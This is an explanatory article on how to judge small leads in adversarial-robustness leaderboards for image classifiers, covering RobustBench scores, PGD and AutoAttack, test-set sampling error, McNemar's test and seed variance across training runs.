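# Comparing the Robustness of Neural Network Architectures: Small Margins and Fixed Training Budgets

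## What does an adversarial benchmark table measure?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier that labels almost every ordinary photograph correctly can still mislabel one that someone has deliberately altered, even if a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it still gives the right label after such changes.

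Many papers on the subject propose a new architecture, meaning a network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. The architecture doesn't include the weights, which are the millions of numbers that training adjusts. These papers often include a table in which the new architecture scores a few tenths of a percentage point higher under attack than older ones (71.1% rather than 70.7%, for example). Whether such a small lead shows anything about the architecture depends on what the scores measure and what else affected them.

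### Perturbation limits and robust accuracy

The most common dataset is CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. By convention, the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8, a limit that researchers write as 8/255, about 3% of the full range. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255. Tables label this kind of limit ℓ∞, which stands for the largest change to any single value.

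Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can check every perturbation directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so whole-number changes of up to 8 in either direction allow as many as 17^3072 altered versions. The exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that changes the label, and count an image as robust if the search fails. The resulting score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better search can only find more failures. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which someone has proved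 that no perturbation within the limit changes the answer. It is a lower bound, often far below the true value.

The definition also assumes that the original label still fits the altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this on the 2,629 test images whose altered versions their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. In 727 cases, at most one of the four chose the original class and no human chose it with high confidence. Some of those pictures had become unrecognisable, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The study is small, with three human labellers from one team, but it suggests that a perfect score at 8/255 is neither attainable nor desirable. The team estimates human performance on the attacked images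 at about 90%.

### Adversarial training

Without a defence, robust accuracy at these limits is essentially nil. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison: it labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.0% under attack. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already perturbed. Bartoldson and colleagues write the goal as

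$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and 𝒟 is the distribution from which such pairs come. The network is f, with weights θ. The perturbation δ holds one change for each colour value, and the condition under "max" keeps the largest of those changes within the limit. L is the loss, which grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. For each image, the inner maximum is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause with the current weights. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over images, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to make that average as small as possible.

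No one can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a small random perturbation and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss. Taking only its sign moves every value by the same amount α, and the projection "proj" clips any change beyond the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps with α = 2/255, so four steps in one direction take a value from its original position to the limit.

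By the same team's count, ten of these inner steps make each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a related architecture, and the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

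### Reading the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

PGD can also test a trained model, but testing needs a harder search than training. The usual choice is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. It runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones. Croce and colleagues maintain RobustBench, which ranks published models by their AutoAttack results. They run the evaluation themselves and also accept results from other attacks. If another attack lowers a model's score, they list the lower score in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy.

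The rows that matter most here come from three papers. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a standard architecture on better synthetic images. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, proposed changes to that architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained larger and smaller versions of the standard architecture on more data.

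The standard architecture is WideResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry signals past groups of layers. WideResNet-70-16 is 70 layers deep, and 16 is its width, a multiplier on the number of channels in each layer. It has 267 million weights, while WideResNet-28-4 has 6 million. The prefix "Ra" marks Peng and colleagues' modified version.

| Source | Architecture | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) | Lead over Wang and colleagues |
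|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | – |
| Peng and colleagues | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.38 points |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 0.90 points |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 3.02 points |

Wang and colleagues' score of 70.69% means that their network classified 7,069 of the 10,000 test images correctly under all four attacks. The previous best score without outside photographs was 66.11%, also with WideResNet-70-16. Wang and colleagues gained 4.58 points with the same architecture, mainly by using a newer image generator to make their synthetic images.

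Peng and colleagues' modified network classified 7,107 of the 10,000 images correctly under attack. Its lead is 38 images, or 0.38 percentage points, and the clean scores differ by two images. The two networks match in depth, width and number of synthetic images, but the leaderboard doesn't list the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the learning rate or the number of settings each team tried before its final run.

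The 73.71% at the bottom of the table is a much bigger step, and it came from a deeper member of the same family, WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples. Wang and colleagues used 100 million (2,000 epochs of 50,000 images). The WideResNet-82-8 result makes it hard to read the table as a ranking of designs. That network has 79 million weights, under a third as many as WideResNet-70-16, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained it with about as much computation as Wang and colleagues had used. It still scored 0.90 points higher, more than twice the modified architecture's lead.

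In spring 2026, WideResNet-94-16 stood first on this leaderboard, Peng and colleagues' network fourth and Wang and colleagues' fifth. Bunzel counted 98 robust models there in July 2026, none newer than 2024. Second place belongs to the same WideResNet with MeanSparse, an operator added after training. This version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel, who uses that score, names it the most robust model. A different attack lowered the score to 73.10%, so it ranks below the original network.

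Higher scores exist outside the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (AAAI 2025), reports 74.97% for a vision transformer trained for 10,000 epochs. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others. *DIGN* (2026) reports 76.11% for a small WideResNet with a defence based on noise. If that noise changes from one query to the next, the score is not comparable with those in the table, because Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with random components on the grounds that randomness makes standard attacks much less effective.

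### Three claims behind one row

A reader who takes the 38 images as evidence for the modified architecture might mean at least three things, and each needs different support.

The narrowest claim is that one trained model is more robust than another to perturbations of up to 8/255 on images like those in CIFAR-10. That is all someone choosing a network to download needs to know. It doesn't matter whether the weights came from a clever design, a good learning rate or luck. The comparison can mislead only through the choice of test images or attack.

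A stronger claim, about an architecture at fixed settings, is that the modified design would tend to win again if both designs were retrained with the same recipe and budget. The training recipe is every training choice other than the architecture, such as the data, optimizer, learning rate, loss and stopping rule. The training budget is the resource that a comparison holds equal, which may be epochs, training examples, arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or time. A single pair of trained networks is weak evidence for this claim, because the worse design can win one comparison. Peng and colleagues ran their own comparisons to test such a claim, using the same training method for both designs so that only the architecture would differ. In one of them, a plain WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.02% on CIFAR-10 and the modified version scored 66.33%.

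Most readers want to know whether the architecture does better in general, across recipes and budgets. Peng and colleagues also claim that it does, and report gains of 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, and 4 to 9 on ImageNet, over several methods of adversarial training and networks of 26 to 267 million weights. The leaderboard gap of 0.38 points is below this range and less than a third of the 1.31 points they found in the comparison above. So even if the modified design is always ahead, the size of its lead varies with the conditions. Wu and colleagues call the leaderboard gap "a mere 0.4%" and infer that further changes to WideResNet are unlikely to bring much. Inferring this from one pair of scores is as risky as inferring a general advantage from them.

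### What else could produce the gap

Five things other than the architecture could put 38 images between two rows.

The first source of uncertainty is sampling error. The 10,000 test images are a sample, and another 10,000 of the same kind would have given both networks somewhat different scores.

Scores also depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Seed variance is the spread of scores between runs that differ only in their seed. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to measure it for every experiment. They trained one smaller network five times and got 63.35% ± 0.12%, but they report no spread for the 70.69%.

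The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes scores for a range of ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 images at a perturbation size of 4/255. A wide residual network scores higher than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

Even minor details of the training recipe matter. Wu and colleagues varied label smoothing, which keeps the network from aiming for full certainty in its answers. Changing it from 0 to 0.1 raised the same transformer's score from 70.52% to 71.07%. That is a bigger change than the lead in question, though some of it may be chance because each setting has only one score. A team that tries more settings for its own design than for the rival's will tend to find more gains of this kind, so the comparison also depends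 on the tuning budget, the number of recipe settings tried for each architecture.

The last factor is the training budget. Two designs may improve at different rates during training, so a comparison after 2,000 epochs shows only how they compare at that point. Wu and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for 2,000 epochs and got 71.31%, just above the modified WideResNet. With 6,000 epochs, the same design reached 72.52%.

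## Can the test set resolve a few tenths of a point?

The scores of the plain WideResNet-70-16 and its modified version differ by 38 images out of 10,000. Running AutoAttack again on the same two trained networks would change their scores very little. The attack has some random steps, but when Croce and colleagues ran it with four different seeds on a smaller WideResNet, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.016 points, or less than two images. If the networks are not retrained, the remaining uncertainty is sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of photographs for the test set.

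### The standard error of one score

Let p be the share of all pictures like those in CIFAR-10 that a network gets right under attack. Give each test image a 1 if the network gets it right and a 0 if not. A 1 turns up with probability p and lies 1 − p above the average. A 0 turns up with probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

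$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Averaging over N independent images divides the variance by N. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of p. At p = 0.7, close to the best scores on the leaderboard, the formula gives these values:

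| Test images (N) | Value of one image | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 point | 4.58 points | ±9.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.45 points | ±2.8 points |
| 5,000 | 0.02 points | 0.65 points | ±1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.46 points | ±0.9 points |
| 50,000 | 0.002 points | 0.20 points | ±0.4 points |

Because N is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many images. *Safety Game* (2025), a paper on selecting safe answers from language models, applies the same formula to systems that always make the same choice from the same options. The finite test set is then the only source of uncertainty, so the paper relies on a benchmark of 11,435 questions for its significance tests. Its two smaller benchmarks, with 221 and 662 questions, give much wider intervals.

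A crude way to judge the 38-image lead is to combine the two networks' standard errors. The variances of independent quantities add, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.64 points. The lead of 0.38 points is 0.6 of that. Two equally robust networks would show a gap at least this large more than half the time.

That would be the right calculation if each network had faced its own 10,000 images, but both faced the same ones.

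### Comparing the networks image by image

Some photographs are easy for both networks and some are hard for both, so a test set with an unusually large share of hard ones lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference between them. The crude calculation ignores this and so tends to overstate the uncertainty in that difference.

A better method compares the two networks image by image. The difference between their scores depends only on the discordant images, which one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If A is the number of images that only the modified network gets right and B the number that only the plain one gets right, the modified network's lead is (A − B)/N.

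McNemar's test uses only these images. If the two networks are equally accurate in general, each is equally likely to be the one that is right on a discordant image, like the toss of a fair coin. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems. Two methods both solve 7 and both fail on 4. Of the other 9, the new method alone solves 8 and the old method alone solves 1, so the new method leads by (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points. Nine fair coin tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly in 20 of their 512 possible sequences, or 3.9% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, the lead is statistically significant.

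For larger numbers, a normal approximation is easier. The count A then has mean (A + B)/2 and variance (A + B)/4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the form in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook:

$$z=\frac{A-B}{\sqrt{A+B}}$$

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) cites a 1998 study by Thomas Dietterich that found this test preferable to the one that treats the two scores as independent.

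### Applying the test to the 38-image lead

The leaderboard gives A − B, which is 38, but not A + B. It lists only each network's total, and the same totals fit very different numbers of discordant images:

| Discordant images | Only the modified network right | Only the plain network right | Standard error of the lead | z | Chance of so large a gap if equally robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 169 | 131 | 0.17 points | 2.2 | 3% |
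| 1,000 | 519 | 481 | 0.32 points | 1.2 | 23% |
| 4,128 | 2,083 | 2,045 | 0.64 points | 0.6 | 55% |

The last row gives the expected result if the two networks' errors were unrelated, and it matches the crude calculation. The lead is significant if the networks disagree on fewer than about 375 images, or 3.8% of the test set. Some researchers use a slightly stricter version of the test. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), for example, calculates the coin-toss probability exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and otherwise subtracts 1 from the gap between A and B. Subtracting 1 would lower the cutoff here to about 355 images.

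So the published accuracies can't settle the matter, because they allow anywhere from 38 to 5,824 discordant images. The corresponding z ranges from 6.2 down to 0.5. Anyone with both sets of weights could count the discordant images by running AutoAttack on each network and recording which images the network still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for such a run on a smaller WideResNet.

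If the networks disagreed on 1,000 images, the 95% interval for the modified network's lead would run from −0.24 to 1.00 points. The modified network could be slightly worse or a full point better, so the result would not show that the two are equally robust. A clearer answer would require more test images than CIFAR-10 has. If the true lead is 0.38 points, an 80% chance of a significant result requires about 54,000 images if the networks disagree on 10% of them, or about 16,000 if they disagree on 3%.

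A count of 300 would be good evidence that one set of weights is more robust than the other to AutoAttack on images like these, assuming the original labels still fit the altered images. It would be much weaker evidence about the two architectures, because retraining either design with a new seed would produce new weights and different discordant images, and McNemar's test does not account for that variation. A larger test set would not solve this problem, since there would still be only one trained network of each design.

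### How many images do current papers use?

Leads of this size are common. In the top 50 of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 30 of the 49 gaps between adjacent models are smaller than 0.38 points. The 13 models from 38th to 50th place are within one point of each other. Many of these ranks could change if the models were tested on another 10,000 images.

Those models were evaluated on the full test set, but many evaluations use fewer images because strong attacks require a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues considered ImageNet's 50,000 validation images too many, so their ImageNet leaderboard uses a fixed random subset of 5,000. They also noticed that using different software library versions could change one model's clean accuracy on those images by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, so they fixed the versions.

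Individual papers often use fewer still. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), for example, compares defences on 1,000 random ImageNet images.

The smallest lead that these test sets can detect depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on 10% of images, a lead becomes significant at the 5% level at about 0.6 points with 10,000 images, 0.9 with 5,000, 2.0 with 1,000 and 2.7 with 512. However rarely the models disagree, a net lead of five images or fewer is never significant. Even if they disagreed on only five images and all five favoured the same model, a result that lopsided would happen by chance 6% of the time. The minimum is therefore six images, which is 0.06 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set but 0.6 points on a set of 1,000.

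A small test set is enough when the differences are large. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports AutoAttack scores on 1,000 ImageNet images of 42.2% for ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, and 62.3% for Swin-L, a large vision transformer. That gap of 201 images is statistically significant no matter how much the two networks' errors overlap. Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, by only 22 images, which is significant only if there are no more than about 125 images that just one of the two classifies correctly.

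Some papers nevertheless present very small leads as improvements. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) proposes a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before a standard network classifies it. It tests the defence on 512 CIFAR-10 images, as five earlier papers did. It reports 77.35% under AutoAttack against 77.08% for the best earlier method, and counts the 0.27 points as a gain. Each image accounts for 0.20 points, and the standard error of each score is about 1.9 points. The reported spread of ±2.14 points comes from three runs on the same 512 images, so it excludes the variation due to the choice of images. If the earlier method's score came from a different 512 images, an image-by-image comparison isn't possible either.

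Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of existing robust networks and tested the modified networks on 2,500 CIFAR images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The largest gain, 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, is about 140 images, too many for sampling error to explain however much the original and modified networks' errors overlap. The smallest gain in the main results, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is about ten images. It is significant only if the two networks differ in correctness on no more than about 26 of the 2,500 images. That is possible because they share most of their weights, but Wang doesn't report the number. In a separate ImageNet experiment, Wang removed parts of the new layer to see what each contributed, and one reduced version beat the original network by 0.1 points. That is about five images, too few to be significant however much the errors overlap.

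## How much do scores change with the random seed?

How much McNemar's test leaves out depends on how far a design's score moves when someone retrains it with a new seed.

### Why identical recipes produce different networks

The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images, and how the program crops or flips each image. In adversarial training, it also determines the starting perturbation for PGD.

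Training magnifies small differences between runs because each update depends on the current weights. Two runs that differ slightly after one step compute different gradients at the next and drift further apart. Researchers have disagreed about whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit in the starting weights caused as much disagreement between the final networks as changing every random choice. This result makes the question less important, although Jordan found that the effect depends on how long training lasts.

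The seed has less effect on simpler models. A regularized linear classifier has one best solution, and when Jordan trained one repeatedly on CIFAR-10, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. In a neural network, the seed helps determine which of many good solutions training reaches.

### Ten thousand runs of one small network

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Each run took 30 seconds. He then trained 500 networks for twice as long, and fine-tuned three larger pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. All the scores are clean accuracy:

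| Network | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 points | 89.01% | 90.83% |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 points | 90.14% | 91.41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 points | 75.25% | 75.69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 points | 74.98% | 75.35% |
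| ImageNet, vision transformer pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 points | 76.63% | 77.09% |

The standard deviation is more useful than the range for comparing two runs, because the range grows with the number of runs. The best and worst of the 10,000 runs differ by 1.82 points, which is more than many published improvements, but 10,000 draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23 would typically span about 1.8 points.

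Picard acknowledged that better training might reduce the spread on CIFAR-10. He had 1,000 hours on one type of graphics processor, so his networks reached only about the accuracy of good networks from 2016. In the 500 longer runs, however, average accuracy stopped rising after 25 epochs and the spread didn't shrink after that, which partly eases this concern. He also suspected that his ImageNet results understate how much networks trained from scratch would vary, because all 50 runs of each network started from the same pretrained weights, except in the last layer.

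He also argued that researchers search for lucky seeds without meaning to. Someone who tries ten harmless changes to a network has in effect tried ten seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.20 points, the highest score among ten equally good networks will be about 0.3 points above average, which is most of the 0.38-point lead of Peng and colleagues' modified WideResNet.

### Are lucky seeds really better?

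Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this by training another nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and found that runs that did well on one half scored barely above average on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was below average on the second. If a lucky seed produced a better network, its advantage should have appeared on both halves.

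The next step was to look at single images. Over the 60,000 runs, 36.2% of the networks classified test image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If these successes were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Each run is therefore like a series of separate coin tosses, one for each image, with a different bias for each image. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get image i wrong. With n test images, the variance of the test score is then

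$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The variation comes from images that some networks get right and others get wrong, since the rest add nothing to this sum. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149.

The small excess over the prediction comes from differences in the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Because variances add, the standard deviation of true accuracy is roughly the square root of 0.149² − 0.145². Jordan's exact estimate is 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation on the test set. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate is 0.034 points.

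Jordan also showed why some spread is unavoidable. Repeated runs tend to be calibrated as a group, so among the images that 30–40% of the networks call cats, about 30–40% are cats. For a two-class task, this implies that the variance of the test score is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. An error rate of 5% on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10.

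After only four epochs, however, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, so some of those networks really were better than others. The seed also mattered more when the test images differed in kind from the training images. The same 1,000 ImageNet networks had an estimated standard deviation of 0.257 points in true accuracy on sketches. Even a learning rate that was slightly too high increased the variance of true accuracy fivefold.

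### Averages and single runs

Picking the best of many runs after full training mostly selects a network that suits the particular test set. Someone downloading a network gains almost nothing from a lucky seed. A gap of 0.2 points between two runs of the same recipe is weak evidence that one network is better than the other.

An average over seeds is more informative, because the coin tosses partly cancel. If s is the standard deviation between runs and each design has k runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

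$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With s = 0.2, this is 0.28 points for single runs and 0.13 points for averages of five. Averaging doesn't remove the sampling error from using the same 10,000 photographs every time.

With very few runs, s itself is uncertain, so the interval has to be wider. For example, *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports that two versions of a system for ordinary image recognition averaged 85.17% and 85.27% over the same three seeds. The difference of 0.10 points has a 95% interval from −0.62 to 0.82. The paper rightly says that this result does not establish equal performance.

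Jordan's results also help with the 38-image lead. McNemar's test already includes the coin tosses on individual images, because they produce discordant images. It leaves out differences in true accuracy between runs of the same design. If these have a standard deviation of τ for both designs, the standard error for a comparison of architectures is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A+B}{N^2}+2\tau^2}$$

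where A + B is again the number of discordant images and N the number of test images. With 300 discordant images, z was 2.2 without this variation. Jordan's value of τ, 0.033 points, barely changes that. With τ = 0.2 points, the standard error is 0.33 points and z falls to 1.1.

A count as low as 300 also looks doubtful. Jordan's figures imply that when the same recipe is run twice, one run is right and the other wrong on about 420 of the 10,000 images, even though both get 94% right. Networks that get only 71% right under attack probably have more borderline images. Two different designs are therefore likely to differ on more than about 375 images, the point above which a 38-image lead is no longer significant.

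### Seed variance of robust accuracy

Jordan measured only clean accuracy. The evidence on robust accuracy comes from papers that trained each network three to ten times. Croce and colleagues found that rerunning AutoAttack on a fixed network barely changes its score, so nearly all the spread in these papers' scores comes from training.

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful recent figures. It compares several methods of adversarial training on two sizes of WideResNet, with three seeds each. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) uses four seeds to test a less compute-intensive kind of adversarial training that perturbs each image in a single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also studies single-step training, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*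 (2025) covers attacks that change only a few pixels. *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops* (Rafid and Sandu, 2023) has the oldest figures and the most runs.

| Source | Network | Attack | Runs per method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | WideResNet-28-4 and 34-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 3 | 0.03–0.48 points |
| Pan | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 4 | 0.20 points |
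| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | 3 | 0.37–0.68 points |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks* | not compared by network | AutoAttack for sparse changes | 3 | 0.2–0.7 points |
| Rafid and Sandu | ResNet-18 and WideResNet-32-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 10 | 0.11–0.58 points |

A standard deviation from three runs is very rough. If the estimate is 0.2 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3. Differences between individual entries therefore mean little, and combining the entries gives a better estimate. Averaging the variances of the 13 CIFAR-10 results from Ye and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 0.29 points.

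If that figure applied to WideResNet-70-16, two runs of the same design would differ by 0.38 points or more about 35% of the time. But it may not apply, since Wang and colleagues' five runs of a smaller network, with their own recipe and synthetic images, had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. With that standard deviation, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time. How likely the gap is to occur by chance depends on the spread for the large network under the recipe in question, which can't be estimated from a single score for each design.

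Some of the differences in Ye and colleagues' results are clearly larger than this noise, but others are not. With the same standard adversarial training, WideResNet-28-4 scored 49.12% and the larger WideResNet-34-10 scored 51.84%, a gap of 2.72 points, or about 12 standard errors. On the larger network, the best version of their new training method beat the older method it builds on by 0.47 points, 53.98% to 53.51%. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that lead is about −0.3 to 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the new method's lead was 1.75 points, and the older method's scores varied by only 0.23.

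Some training methods fail completely on some seeds. Single-step adversarial training can cause catastrophic overfitting, where the network stays robust to the single-step attack used in training but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while clean accuracy rose. Pan's base method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. The standard deviation of 0.20 points comes from a version with a safeguard that resets the weights to a running average when robustness on held-out images drops. Without the safeguard, a mean and standard deviation would combine successful and collapsed runs and describe neither group.

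A small spread also doesn't show that the attack was strong enough. Rafid and Sandu added a feedback loop to WideResNet-32-10 and got 73.10% accuracy under PGD, 13 points above the best earlier method in their comparison. The standard deviation over ten runs was 0.30 points, so the result is repeatable, but the spread could be just as small if PGD failed in the same way every time.

### Does certified robustness vary more?

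Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, report far larger variation. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The networks for each dataset differed only in their seed. Le and Cao then used a program to try to certify each network's answers on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

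| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Mean share certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The papers' largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Because the standard deviations of 28.9 and 11.8 points are larger than all of these gains, Le and Cao consider the published improvements likely unconvincing.

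The MNIST variation reflects real differences between the networks. With 100 images, independent coin tosses could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Jordan found the opposite for clean accuracy. On Mars, the small test set may explain much of the variation, because most of the standard deviations are only slightly above 5 points and the correlations range from 0.31 to 0.83.

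The inference from these networks to those in the 11 papers is much weaker. Le and Cao used ordinary training, with no adversarial examples and nothing to make the networks easier to certify. Many of the surveyed papers propose training methods or architectures designed to do that. These might make certified scores much more stable from run to run, but finding out would require retraining some of the networks with several seeds.

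The spread across seeds also depends on the perturbation limit. Between limits of 0.006 and 0.008, the average share of certified MNIST images falls by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the networks' tolerance, or 14% of the limit. This difference is real, but it produces a large spread in scores because the share of certified images falls steeply around this limit. At a much smaller limit, nearly every image would pass for every seed, and at a much larger one, nearly every image would fail.

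The contrast with clean accuracy is partly due to the stopping rule. Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, which keeps the accuracies close together. This rule also lets the networks train for different lengths of time, which could affect how easy they are to certify.

Finally, Le and Cao test whether the spread of their own networks exceeds 8.5 or 9.85 points, but they don't test any of the published gains. The error of a gain depends on how many runs were averaged. It would be √2 times the standard deviation between single runs if a paper compared one run of each method, and less than half that standard deviation if it compared averages of ten runs each. Le and Cao make a good case for reporting the variation between seeds, but they don't show that the 11 improvements are due to chance.

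Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found much less dependence on the seed with a different measure. They trained MNIST networks with five seeds, both with and without adversarial training, and searched for the smallest changes to an image that would alter the network's answer. For the one image they examined across seeds, the size of these changes varied less than it did between images for a single seed. Both studies can be right, because Le and Cao counted how many images passed a fixed limit, and many images can cross that limit when the size of the smallest change shifts slightly from run to run.

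### When the architecture matters more than the seed

Some comparisons of architectures are reliable despite seed variance. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 randomly generated convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once each. The networks needed similar amounts of computation but differed in the depth, width and internal structure of their layers. To check whether single runs were good enough, the team chose one design slightly better than average and one slightly worse, and trained each 250 times. The two sets of error rates had essentially no overlap.

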